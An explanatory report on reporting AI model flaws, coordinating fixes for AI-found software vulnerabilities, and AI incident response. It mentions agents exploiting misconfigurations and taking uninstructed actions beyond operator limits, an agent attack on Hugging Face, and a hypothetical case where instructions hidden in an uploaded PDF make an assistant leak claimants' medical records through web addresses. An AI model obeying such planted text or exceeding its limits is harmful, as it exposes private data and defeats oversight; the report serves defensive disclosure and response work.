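Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws and helped to fix confusing wording and add missing options. Nobody has yet shown that the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs. A central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is a good reason for FLARE-AI to keep no copy of reports by default. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes another way to route reports, in which a coordination centre tags each one and developers subscribe to the tags for their own models.

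Once both developers have the report, the researcher agrees on an embargo with them, a period during which nobody publishes the flaw. Software embargoes have typically lasted a few months. If Model A's developer finishes its repair in two weeks and its announcement reveals how the attack works, people will try the attack on Model B, so both companies should keep to the same publication date. The embargo also needs a fixed end, or a slow developer could delay publication indefinitely. During the embargo, the researcher should still be free to warn governments and other affected developers.

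Model A's developer now says it has repaired the flaw. The researcher repeats the test and gets no successes in 50 attempts, but a true success rate of nearly 6 percent could still produce that result, and Model B's measured rate was 6 percent before any repair. The researcher would need about 300 attempts without a success to conclude that the rate is probably no higher than 1 percent. The researcher should also try reworded versions, in case the new filter blocks only the original prompt, and harmless questions on the same subject, in case the filter now blocks those too. If the attack still works occasionally, the published account should give the remaining rate.

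When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish the model versions, the test dates, the number of attempts, and the prompt's success rates before and after the repair. Other developers can learn from these details without seeing the prompt, which may still work on untested models.

### Protecting researchers who act in good faith

The test above might break both companies' usage policies, because the researcher deliberately asked for forbidden content. A developer could close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk by Shayne Longpre, reports that researchers also worry about hurting their chances of later getting a job at these companies.

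A legal safe harbour is a commitment not to punish people who follow agreed rules for good-faith research. Researchers who study ordinary software already have some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to CyberScoop. But testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice may not count as "security research". *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

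Company policies have a similar gap. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67 percent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and in 18 percent of those that didn't. But a clause may not help a researcher whose subject is outside the policy's scope. Vendors usually accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it (90 percent), but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27 percent).

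Developers object to opening their programmes further. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the feedback tools in its products to a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are campaigning for change, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. UK AISI's results suggest that no developer has yet blocked every class. Still, even a partial fix depends on someone describing the attack, which users can't do with a thumbs-down button.

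Early publication is a more serious concern, since criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Companies address this with nondisclosure agreements, but an embargo with an end date gives the same protection while the developer works on the fix. Anthropic forbids participants in its programme for finding jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons from revealing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. Secrecy after a fix protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public.

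A safe harbour could also protect people who want the dangerous answers for themselves. IBM (2025) limits its protection to testing designed to avoid harm, and the standard terms of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, don't protect extortion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. None of these conditions lets a developer tell whether someone is a researcher at the time they ask about nerve agents. It would be reasonable to require researchers to register before testing the most dangerous subjects, but that doesn't justify denying protection to everyone else.

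Developers may also be reluctant to acknowledge reports because a record of known flaws could help someone who later sues them for negligence. Ignoring a report gives them little protection, though, because the researcher still has a copy.

A company offering a safe harbour can promise not to sue, but it can't bind prosecutors or other developers. It also can't authorise anyone to possess child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to hold even as evidence of a flaw. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material and tells people reporting it which authorities to contact.

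### What researchers could use by late 2026

Piao and colleagues found that 36 percent of AI vendors had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, although only 8 percent of the companies that supply the models themselves lacked one. A channel for software defects may not help someone report a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Both paid for reports involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from accepted researchers who had signed nondisclosure agreements.

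Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that let people use Fable 5 for hacking is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It set up the programme after the US government restricted access to the model, so government pressure may have led it to allow the openness researchers had requested without success.

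Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI offered an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It gives researchers clearer permission, but only at companies that choose to adopt it.

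Britain's government has given the most specific advice. Professional Security reports that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre drew up principles for programmes that accept or pay for reports of safeguard bypasses. UK AISI also looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems under voluntary arrangements, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The principles and arrangements help developers that already want reports, but don't require others to accept any.

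The US AI Action Plan favoured existing channels for reporting flaws in AI models, as Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* noted. One such channel is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software fixes between researchers and companies since 1988 and can receive reports from FLARE-AI. The CVE Program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. But that authority covers vulnerabilities their models discover in other software, so it doesn't help a researcher who has found a flaw in the models.

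## Coordinating repairs when AI finds software vulnerabilities

Vulnerabilities in ordinary software are easier to define than flaws in a model, and a programmer can usually fix them for good. But AI now finds a lot of them, and the number of people who can write the fixes has not grown as fast as the number of disclosures. Google's threat researchers reported that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026).

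Much of the affected code is open source, which anyone can read, use and change. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, reviewing changes and publishing new versions. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* covers 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Nick Wellnhofer stepped down in September 2025 after years of little income from maintaining libxml2, a library that many programs and operating systems use to read structured documents.

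### What Project Glasswing found, and what maintainers fixed

The most detailed published figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Trusted partners use Anthropic's restricted Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. These figures all come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't check most of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail "a big problem".

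Anthropic publishes more about the open-source work on a dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted in May and Anthropic (2026) last updated in November. These numbers are also self-reported.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
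| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 150 a week and its count of patches by about 23. Maintainers received more reports than that, because Anthropic stopped counting many that it later found were duplicates of its own findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Some of the gap will close by itself, since patches take time. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

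VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 217 fixes, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to definitions. VulnCheck's count covers findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the dashboard includes every reported vulnerability for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Neither number measures how many users installed the fixes.

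VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also credited Anthropic with 442 CVE records, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. I'd be cautious about that conclusion, because private disclosure is meant to keep vulnerabilities out of attackers' hands.

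The criticism of quality is stronger. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real applies only to the 6,376 that outside security firms have reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The 94.2 percent includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. The models also overrate severity. Of the findings that Mythos rated high or critical and that people had checked by May, 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were that severe.

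Companies fix vulnerabilities in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It explained that open-source fixes are slower because they usually require volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

### How Gold Eagle is set up

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Its tasks are to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm vulnerabilities, and coordinate repairs and patch distribution. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to the Federal Register.

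The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline, and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) run it with industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Membership is voluntary. Officials declined to name the companies involved, according to Hadas Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* for CNN. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but mostly doesn't direct companies to make them, and at its launch the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

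Reports go through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a CISA-sponsored online platform that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) already ran. Vendors use it to discuss vulnerabilities with CERT/CC, and anyone can submit a report without an account, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE* page. Gold Eagle adds a way to take in AI-generated reports in bulk and sort them. According to Mondaq, people with ordinary reports should keep using VINCE, and those under attack should use the usual incident channels.

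### One report, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a contractor for a water utility uses an AI model to look for vulnerabilities in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Two volunteers maintain the library. The model finds that a malformed file makes the library write outside its allotted memory, which might let an attacker run commands.

**Intake.** The contractor submits the library's version, the malformed file and instructions for reproducing the error. Software then analyses the report and ranks it for CERT/CC's analysts. Some private programmes try to reduce the number of reports at this stage. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), HackerOne now verifies researchers' identities, and the cryptocurrency project Firedancer makes them destroy one SOL for each report they want considered for a reward. Such a charge deters spam, but also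 honest people who aren't sure they have found anything.

**Validation.** An analyst opens the file with a clean copy of the library to see whether the error occurs, then checks whether an attacker could trigger it. This could happen if, for example, a mail server uses the library to open attachments from strangers. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about invalid reports is "probably a bit outdated", since organisations have become better at using the models, although curl's maintainers would probably disagree.

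Analysts have to check whether a new finding duplicates an earlier one. Another company's AI may have found the same error with a different file and described it differently, so the analyst has to compare the affected lines of code and ask whether one fix would stop both attacks. This is easy to get wrong. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

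Which vulnerabilities should be repaired first depends mostly on whether attackers are already exploiting them and whether the affected systems can be reached from the internet. CISA ranks vulnerabilities for federal agencies partly through the deadlines it sets. When it listed two exploited vulnerabilities in Ivanti's remote-access product on 30 October, it gave agencies three days to deal with one and two weeks for the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026).

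**Disclosure.** CERT/CC tells the two volunteers about the vulnerability, along with any companies it knows to have the library in their products. By convention, the finder publishes the vulnerability 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for everyone involved to publish at the same time.

**Patching.** The volunteers correct the code and test it, but users still need a new version to get the fix. Some fixes are in a project's main code but not in any released version, a problem that the researcher Roi Nisimi calls "backport gaps" in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Once the new version is out, attackers can compare it with the old one to find the defect. Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working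 attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

Patching quickly has its own risks. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. A bank might reasonably accept that for its website, but a water utility that can't risk stopping its pumps may prefer a temporary workaround, such as blocking compressed files at its mail gateway, while it waits for a tested patch.

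### Where the backlog comes from

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week and 200 are duplicates. Of the remaining 800, 30 percent are invalid, which leaves 560 real vulnerabilities. Maintainers repair 200 a week, so the backlog grows by 360 a week, or nearly 19,000 a year.

To compare the steps, suppose also that the maintainers do all the work themselves, and that checking a report takes one hour and repairing a vulnerability takes ten. They work 3,000 hours a week and spend 1,000 of them checking reports.

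| Change | Repairs per week | Weekly growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 360 |
| A clearinghouse removes all duplicate and invalid reports first | 244 | 316 |
| A clearinghouse does all the checking | 300 | 260 |
| Each repair takes five hours instead of ten | 400 | 160 |

Faster repair helps most. Even a perfect filter for duplicate and invalid reports would reduce the backlog's growth by only 44 a week, because the 560 real vulnerabilities would still need fixing. Filtering would matter more if checking reports took longer or if more reports were duplicate or invalid.

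Ranking vulnerabilities can stop the backlog from growing without any extra repairs. If analysts could safely set aside 70 percent of the real vulnerabilities, only 168 a week would need a fix, which the maintainers could already manage. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk. But the software would still contain the vulnerabilities that were set aside, and FOSS Force's *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that AI makes it easier to combine several minor defects into a serious attack. Analysts would have to revisit their decisions whenever someone found a new combination.

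The most useful thing an AI company can send a maintainer is a tested fix along with the report. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that the tricky part is then working with the project, because open source has always depended on trust. Before accepting a stranger's patch, a maintainer has to be sure it doesn't introduce a new vulnerability. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, including patching, according to TNW (2026). The credits pay for the use of AI, but maintainers still have to find time to review what it writes.

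Gold Eagle could help with every step if it has enough people. A White House official told reporters that industry and government engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" vulnerabilities, but the government hasn't disclosed how many engineers there are. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have the funding for enough analysts. Without enough analysts, reports would wait at CERT/CC instead of in the maintainers' inboxes.

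### Who hears first

The vendor or maintainer has to know early, because nobody else can fix the product for everyone. It's less clear when to tell a water utility that uses the product. An early warning would let the utility disconnect a vulnerable system, but each extra recipient could leak the vulnerability, and a utility that can't patch or disconnect anything gains little from knowing.

A sensible default is to tell the utility once it can act on the information, which may be shortly before publication. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the argument for secrecy is much weaker, and the utility should get a warning at once, even without a patch. Gold Eagle has not published its own rule. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for each vulnerability.

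Private programmes can favour their customers. Lightwell, a repair service run by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, contributes fixes to the original open-source projects while "maintaining embargo protections" for participants. A customer could therefore have a fix before other users know there is a problem. That is probably better than no fix, but the hospitals and small utilities that can't pay would be exposed the longest.

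Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity vulnerabilities only as public posts, because of what they called an "avalanche" of reports, according to Cornelißen. This saves them the work of running a private process and lets other developers help. Attackers can also read the posts, so the policy depends on people rating severity correctly.

### The danger of one store

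Attackers could use a database of unrepaired vulnerabilities to break into the affected software. Moussouris called VINCE's growing collection "a juicy target" and asked why anyone would attack a thousand software projects separately if they could find all the bugs in one place.

Anthropic's own records pose a similar risk, since it knows of thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities. Its public ledger partly addresses this risk. For each finding that Anthropic has yet to report, the ledger lists only the date and a hash, the kind of short code that the bank in the earlier example used to identify a poisoned file. These entries would not show a thief how to attack the software, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

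The clearinghouse can't use hashes to find duplicate reports, because two researchers who describe the same vulnerability differently will produce different hashes. Gold Eagle needs the details of each vulnerability to match reports. It can limit the damage from a theft by keeping working attack code on a separate system, restricting each analyst to assigned cases, and deleting sensitive material once most users have installed the patch. It could also accept only cases that affect many products and leave ordinary ones with vendors, since most researchers will still report to vendors first.

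### Whether an intelligence agency may keep a vulnerability

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a vulnerability the vendor doesn't know of or keep it secret for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, a board of intelligence, defence and civilian agencies weighs the value of keeping the vulnerability secret against the danger to the product's users. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. The board must periodically reconsider any decision to keep a vulnerability secret.

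The best-known example of the danger of keeping vulnerabilities secret is EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a defect in Windows. Someone stole the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the victims' delay in installing it also contributed to the damage.

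Intelligence agencies reply that access to a hostile government's computers can prevent attacks, and that disclosing one vulnerability can end an operation that took years to build. AI weakens this argument in two ways: a rival with a similar model is more likely to find the same vulnerability, and agencies can find replacements more easily. But if defenders patch most of the vulnerabilities AI discovers, the few that remain will be more valuable to agencies, which will be more reluctant to disclose them.

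Gold Eagle makes the question harder because the Department of War helps to run it and the NSA has a formal advisory role. The executive order and the White House's announcement don't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so a company that reports a vulnerability can't tell from them whether an agency could exploit it before a patch is ready. I think the government should publicly rule this out for anything companies submit. Even one confirmed case would probably discourage enough reports to outweigh the benefit of exploiting the vulnerability.

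### Liability

If a company reports an unrepaired vulnerability in its own product, the report could help someone sue it later, as could a record of known model flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that unclear protections could make companies hesitate to report, especially when no fix exists. He wants the law amended to protect companies that report their own vulnerabilities.

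The 2015 information-sharing law protects some of this sharing while it remains in force. Mondaq advised companies unsure whether the law fully covers their work with Gold Eagle to ask a lawyer about other protections, such as their participation contract. A contract can require the government to keep information confidential, but customers could still sue over a break-in.

Protection should cover reporting a vulnerability, but the company should remain responsible for what it does next. Otherwise, a company could easily avoid blame by reporting a vulnerability and then ignoring it. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

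### Results by December 2026

Gold Eagle produced few public results in its first months. In late October Gazlay said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them. The government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many vulnerabilities it has helped to fix or how long the fixes took. In August Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

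IBM and Red Hat announced in October that their Lightwell project had fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Java libraries, which many business programs use. This result is self-reported. The companies committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to the project, and its early customers include Bank of America, Citi and Visa, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026).

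Lightwell's method also differs from Gold Eagle's. When a customer reports a vulnerability, Red Hat writes a fix for the exact version the customer runs, even if it is old. Red Hat then checks with the original project that the fix is technically acceptable and delivers a finished package. This addresses the slowest step in the backlog example and spares the customer a risky upgrade, but it is expensive and serves large companies first. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has also created a clearinghouse, called Akrites, and Chainguard has created one called Athena.

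Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Corridor, argues that the private sector is doing so well that the government needn't step in. He may be right about finding and repairing vulnerabilities, but the government knows more than any company about the plans of foreign hackers. Lorenc, who runs one of the private efforts, also thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it.

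States have done less about repair so far. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August 2026 to help find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator advised the banks and insurers it supervises to review whether their deadlines for finding and fixing vulnerabilities are still short enough, but it has not set up a comparable programme.

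## Writing an incident response plan for AI systems

Attackers will exploit some vulnerabilities before anyone fixes them. The affected organisation then has to find out what is happening, stop it and restore its systems. This is called incident response, and most large organisations already have a plan for it. Adapting that plan to AI makes more sense than writing a separate one, because the same staff will handle AI incidents.

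### The ordinary cycle

The current US guidance is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3), published in April 2025 (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Under it, an organisation prepares, detects an incident, contains it, removes the cause, recovers and learns from what happened. According to the guidance, most organisations recovered within a day or two when the previous edition came out in 2012, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. NIST therefore advises teams to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until recovery is complete.

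NIST left out detailed instructions because they change too often. It referred readers to the playbooks CISA published in 2021. A playbook lists the steps for handling a particular kind of incident.

### Preparing for an AI incident

NIST recommends automatically updated inventories of hardware, software and services. For AI agents, the inventory also has to cover the credentials (passwords and access tokens) that each agent uses to log in to other systems. If a scheduling agent misbehaves, responders need to know that it has access to the payroll database before they can cut off that access.

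An ordinary log might show that an account opened a file, but not that the account belonged to an AI assistant that had just read an email telling it to do so. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the most detailed industry guidance, therefore recommends recording each prompt and answer, the model's version, the documents it retrieved and its tool calls (requests to other programs). A session number links these records. They take up a lot of space and contain personal data, so the coalition advises setting a retention period when designing the system.

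Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off. NIST wants the response policy to specify who may disconnect or shut down equipment. In the coalition's sample plan, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team is consulted first. That may be too slow if an agent is copying files at three in the morning. It seems safer to let the analyst on duty cut off an agent's tools at once, but require someone senior to approve a full shutdown. A false alarm might then interrupt web access for an hour, for example, instead of taking the whole system down for a day.

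A customer that rents a model can disconnect its own systems but can't switch the model off for everyone. The customer's contract should therefore cover how quickly the provider will help and how long the provider keeps logs.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. If a model decides which hospital scans are urgent, for example, the plan might be for doctors to sort the scans themselves until engineers understand the fault. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

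### Containment and evidence

The right way to contain an incident depends on how the AI system works. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting the memory of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, quarantining the sources of one that looks up documents, and disabling an agent's tools. It also suggests lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. This is a weak remedy because the model's most likely answer may be the harmful one.

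Resetting an agent's memory can destroy evidence, so the coalition advises making copies before containment. But the agent can keep leaking data while someone makes the copies. Blocking its network connection before copying stops the leak and usually leaves the memory intact.

Investigators can't rely on reproducing the incident, because a hostile email, like a jailbreak, may work only some of the time. If the email hijacks an assistant in 30 percent of attempts, there is a 17 percent chance that it will fail five times in a row and investigators will wrongly clear it. Saving a copy of the assistant's original output avoids this problem.

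If investigators use AI to search the logs, the hostile instructions in those logs could hijack the second AI too. The coalition recommends considering an isolated environment for such tools.

### Recovery without a patch

Flaws in a model often can't be patched. If someone poisoned the model or an update went wrong, engineers can restore an earlier version, along with its settings and the documents it searched. This is less useful against prompt injection, because the earlier version will probably follow malicious instructions too. In that case, engineers have to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds.

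Teams also have to check that the earlier version is genuine. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) announced both the response framework and guidance on signing models. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered a file since its owner signed it, but a model poisoned before it was signed will still pass.

Stolen model weights are the hardest case, because the thief keeps a working copy whatever the developer does. The developer can fix the security flaw, replace its passwords and work out which version the thief took. If it switched off its own service, it would hurt customers without affecting the stolen copy. The most useful remaining step is to warn other people. If the model is good at hacking, the government and operators of critical infrastructure need to know that a criminal may be running it without safeguards. The developer should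 also check whether the thief could extract private training data from the weights.

### What the AI Action Plan produced

By December 2026 the AI Action Plan's requests on incident response had produced uneven results.

| Request | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST-led standards and practices for response teams | Ten voluntary practices, mainly for AI developers; an update to the general guidance still planned |
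| Portable equipment for response teams | Not among the main future tasks that NIST listed in November |
| AI in CISA's response playbooks | Unclear |
| Security chiefs to consult chief AI officers during incidents | A federal working group on AI security governance, but no published consultation procedure that is easy to identify |

NIST began its work on AI incident response with a workshop in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second category matters because a plan written only for attacks would miss many failures. In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95 percent involved no attacker. The true share is probably lower, since companies often keep attacks quiet, and the data predate today's chatbots and agents.

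At the same workshop, Nelson asked which real incidents justified new guidance (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The question is useful because some incidents involve AI only on the attacker's side. A company that falls for a phishing email must respond in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from 2 November, still listed the update to SP 800-61 as future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans to look at how logging should change. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, where participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may happen faster than people can react.

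The most concrete result so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. NIST presented it as progress on the Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, the setting in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They also recommend having ways to terminate an agent quickly, checking the monitoring itself, and strengthening containment before restarting the agent.

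These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent that follows an instruction hidden in a document doesn't qualify, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. A government office whose assistant follows such an instruction would have to rely mainly on ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

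In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the ten practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the practices is for developers to coordinate with affected parties. But a company that an outside agent has broken into doesn't control the agent or its logs, so it needs different instructions from those given to developers.

NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft published in December 2025. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. This is much broader than incident response, but the profile can help an organisation check its preparations for gaps.

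The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST (2026), people wanted both advice for managers and practical resources for the staff who run AI systems. In May, a NIST manager expected the next version that summer, along with sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). But NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and no new draft appears to have come out by December.

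Under the Action Plan, federal agencies are to revise their playbooks after CISA updates its own, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. In November 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still recommending that CISA involve AI companies in the update. It is unclear whether CISA has finished the update. The January 2025 information-sharing playbook is no substitute because it covers what to tell partners in much more detail than how an agency should run its own response.

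The council of federal security chiefs had set up a working group on AI security governance by October 2026, according to MeriTalk. The group is developing ways for security chiefs to make faster decisions. That could improve cooperation with chief AI officers, but it falls far short of a rule about whom to consult during an incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to extending existing incident response to AI is more specific and includes a confirmation procedure for chief AI officers.

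### What exercises can find

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran two on AI in 2024 while preparing the information-sharing playbook. The first, in June, brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The second, in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data, involved an AI incident in financial services. CISA does not appear to have published a detailed account of participants' mistakes, so outsiders can't tell how well a real response would have gone.

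In-Q-Tel runs hour-long exercises that cover AI failures as well as attacks. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The security team has no intruder to remove and can't decide by itself whether officials should keep trusting the tool. Brennen concludes that few organisations are prepared for AI failures, though the presentation gives no figures for this.

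In October 2026 the federal security chiefs were preparing their second governmentwide tabletop exercise. MeriTalk did not report whether it would involve AI.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises and separate technical drills. Drills can expose problems that don't come up in discussion. For instance, participants in a tabletop exercise may all agree to revoke an agent's access token, but a drill may reveal that the only engineer who knows how to do it is away.

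### A hostile document in the case files

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits uses an AI assistant to search case files, summarise medical letters and look things up on the web. The agency rents the underlying model from an AI company.

At 9:10 on Monday, a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise a PDF that someone uploaded to a claim. The PDF contains hidden instructions for the assistant to search for other claimants' records and add what it finds to the addresses of web pages it requests. Whoever runs the website hosting those pages can read the records in its visitor log.

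At 9:35 the monitoring software raises an alert because the assistant has made more than 50 requests to an unfamiliar site. The analyst on duty sees medical details in the web addresses it requested and blocks the assistant's web access at the network gateway. The agency's plan lets her do this without asking anyone. She doesn't tell the assistant to stop, because it might not obey, and she doesn't restart it, because that would erase its memory of the session.

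An incident lead takes over at 9:50. The team copies the PDF, the conversation, the assistant's memory and the gateway's logs. It also saves the model's version number, its standing instructions and the raw record of every search and web request. The lead computes a hash for each copy and, because the evidence contains medical records, limits access to it. She also asks the AI company to preserve its logs, which it might otherwise delete on schedule.

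At 10:30 the agency's security chief has to decide whether to shut down the whole assistant. He calls the chief AI officer, who knows which offices depend on it, and the head of claims, who expects staff to work at about half speed without it. He shuts the assistant down and revokes its credentials. Under the plan, he could have done this alone if neither had answered within ten minutes. Both he and the chief AI officer must approve a restart.

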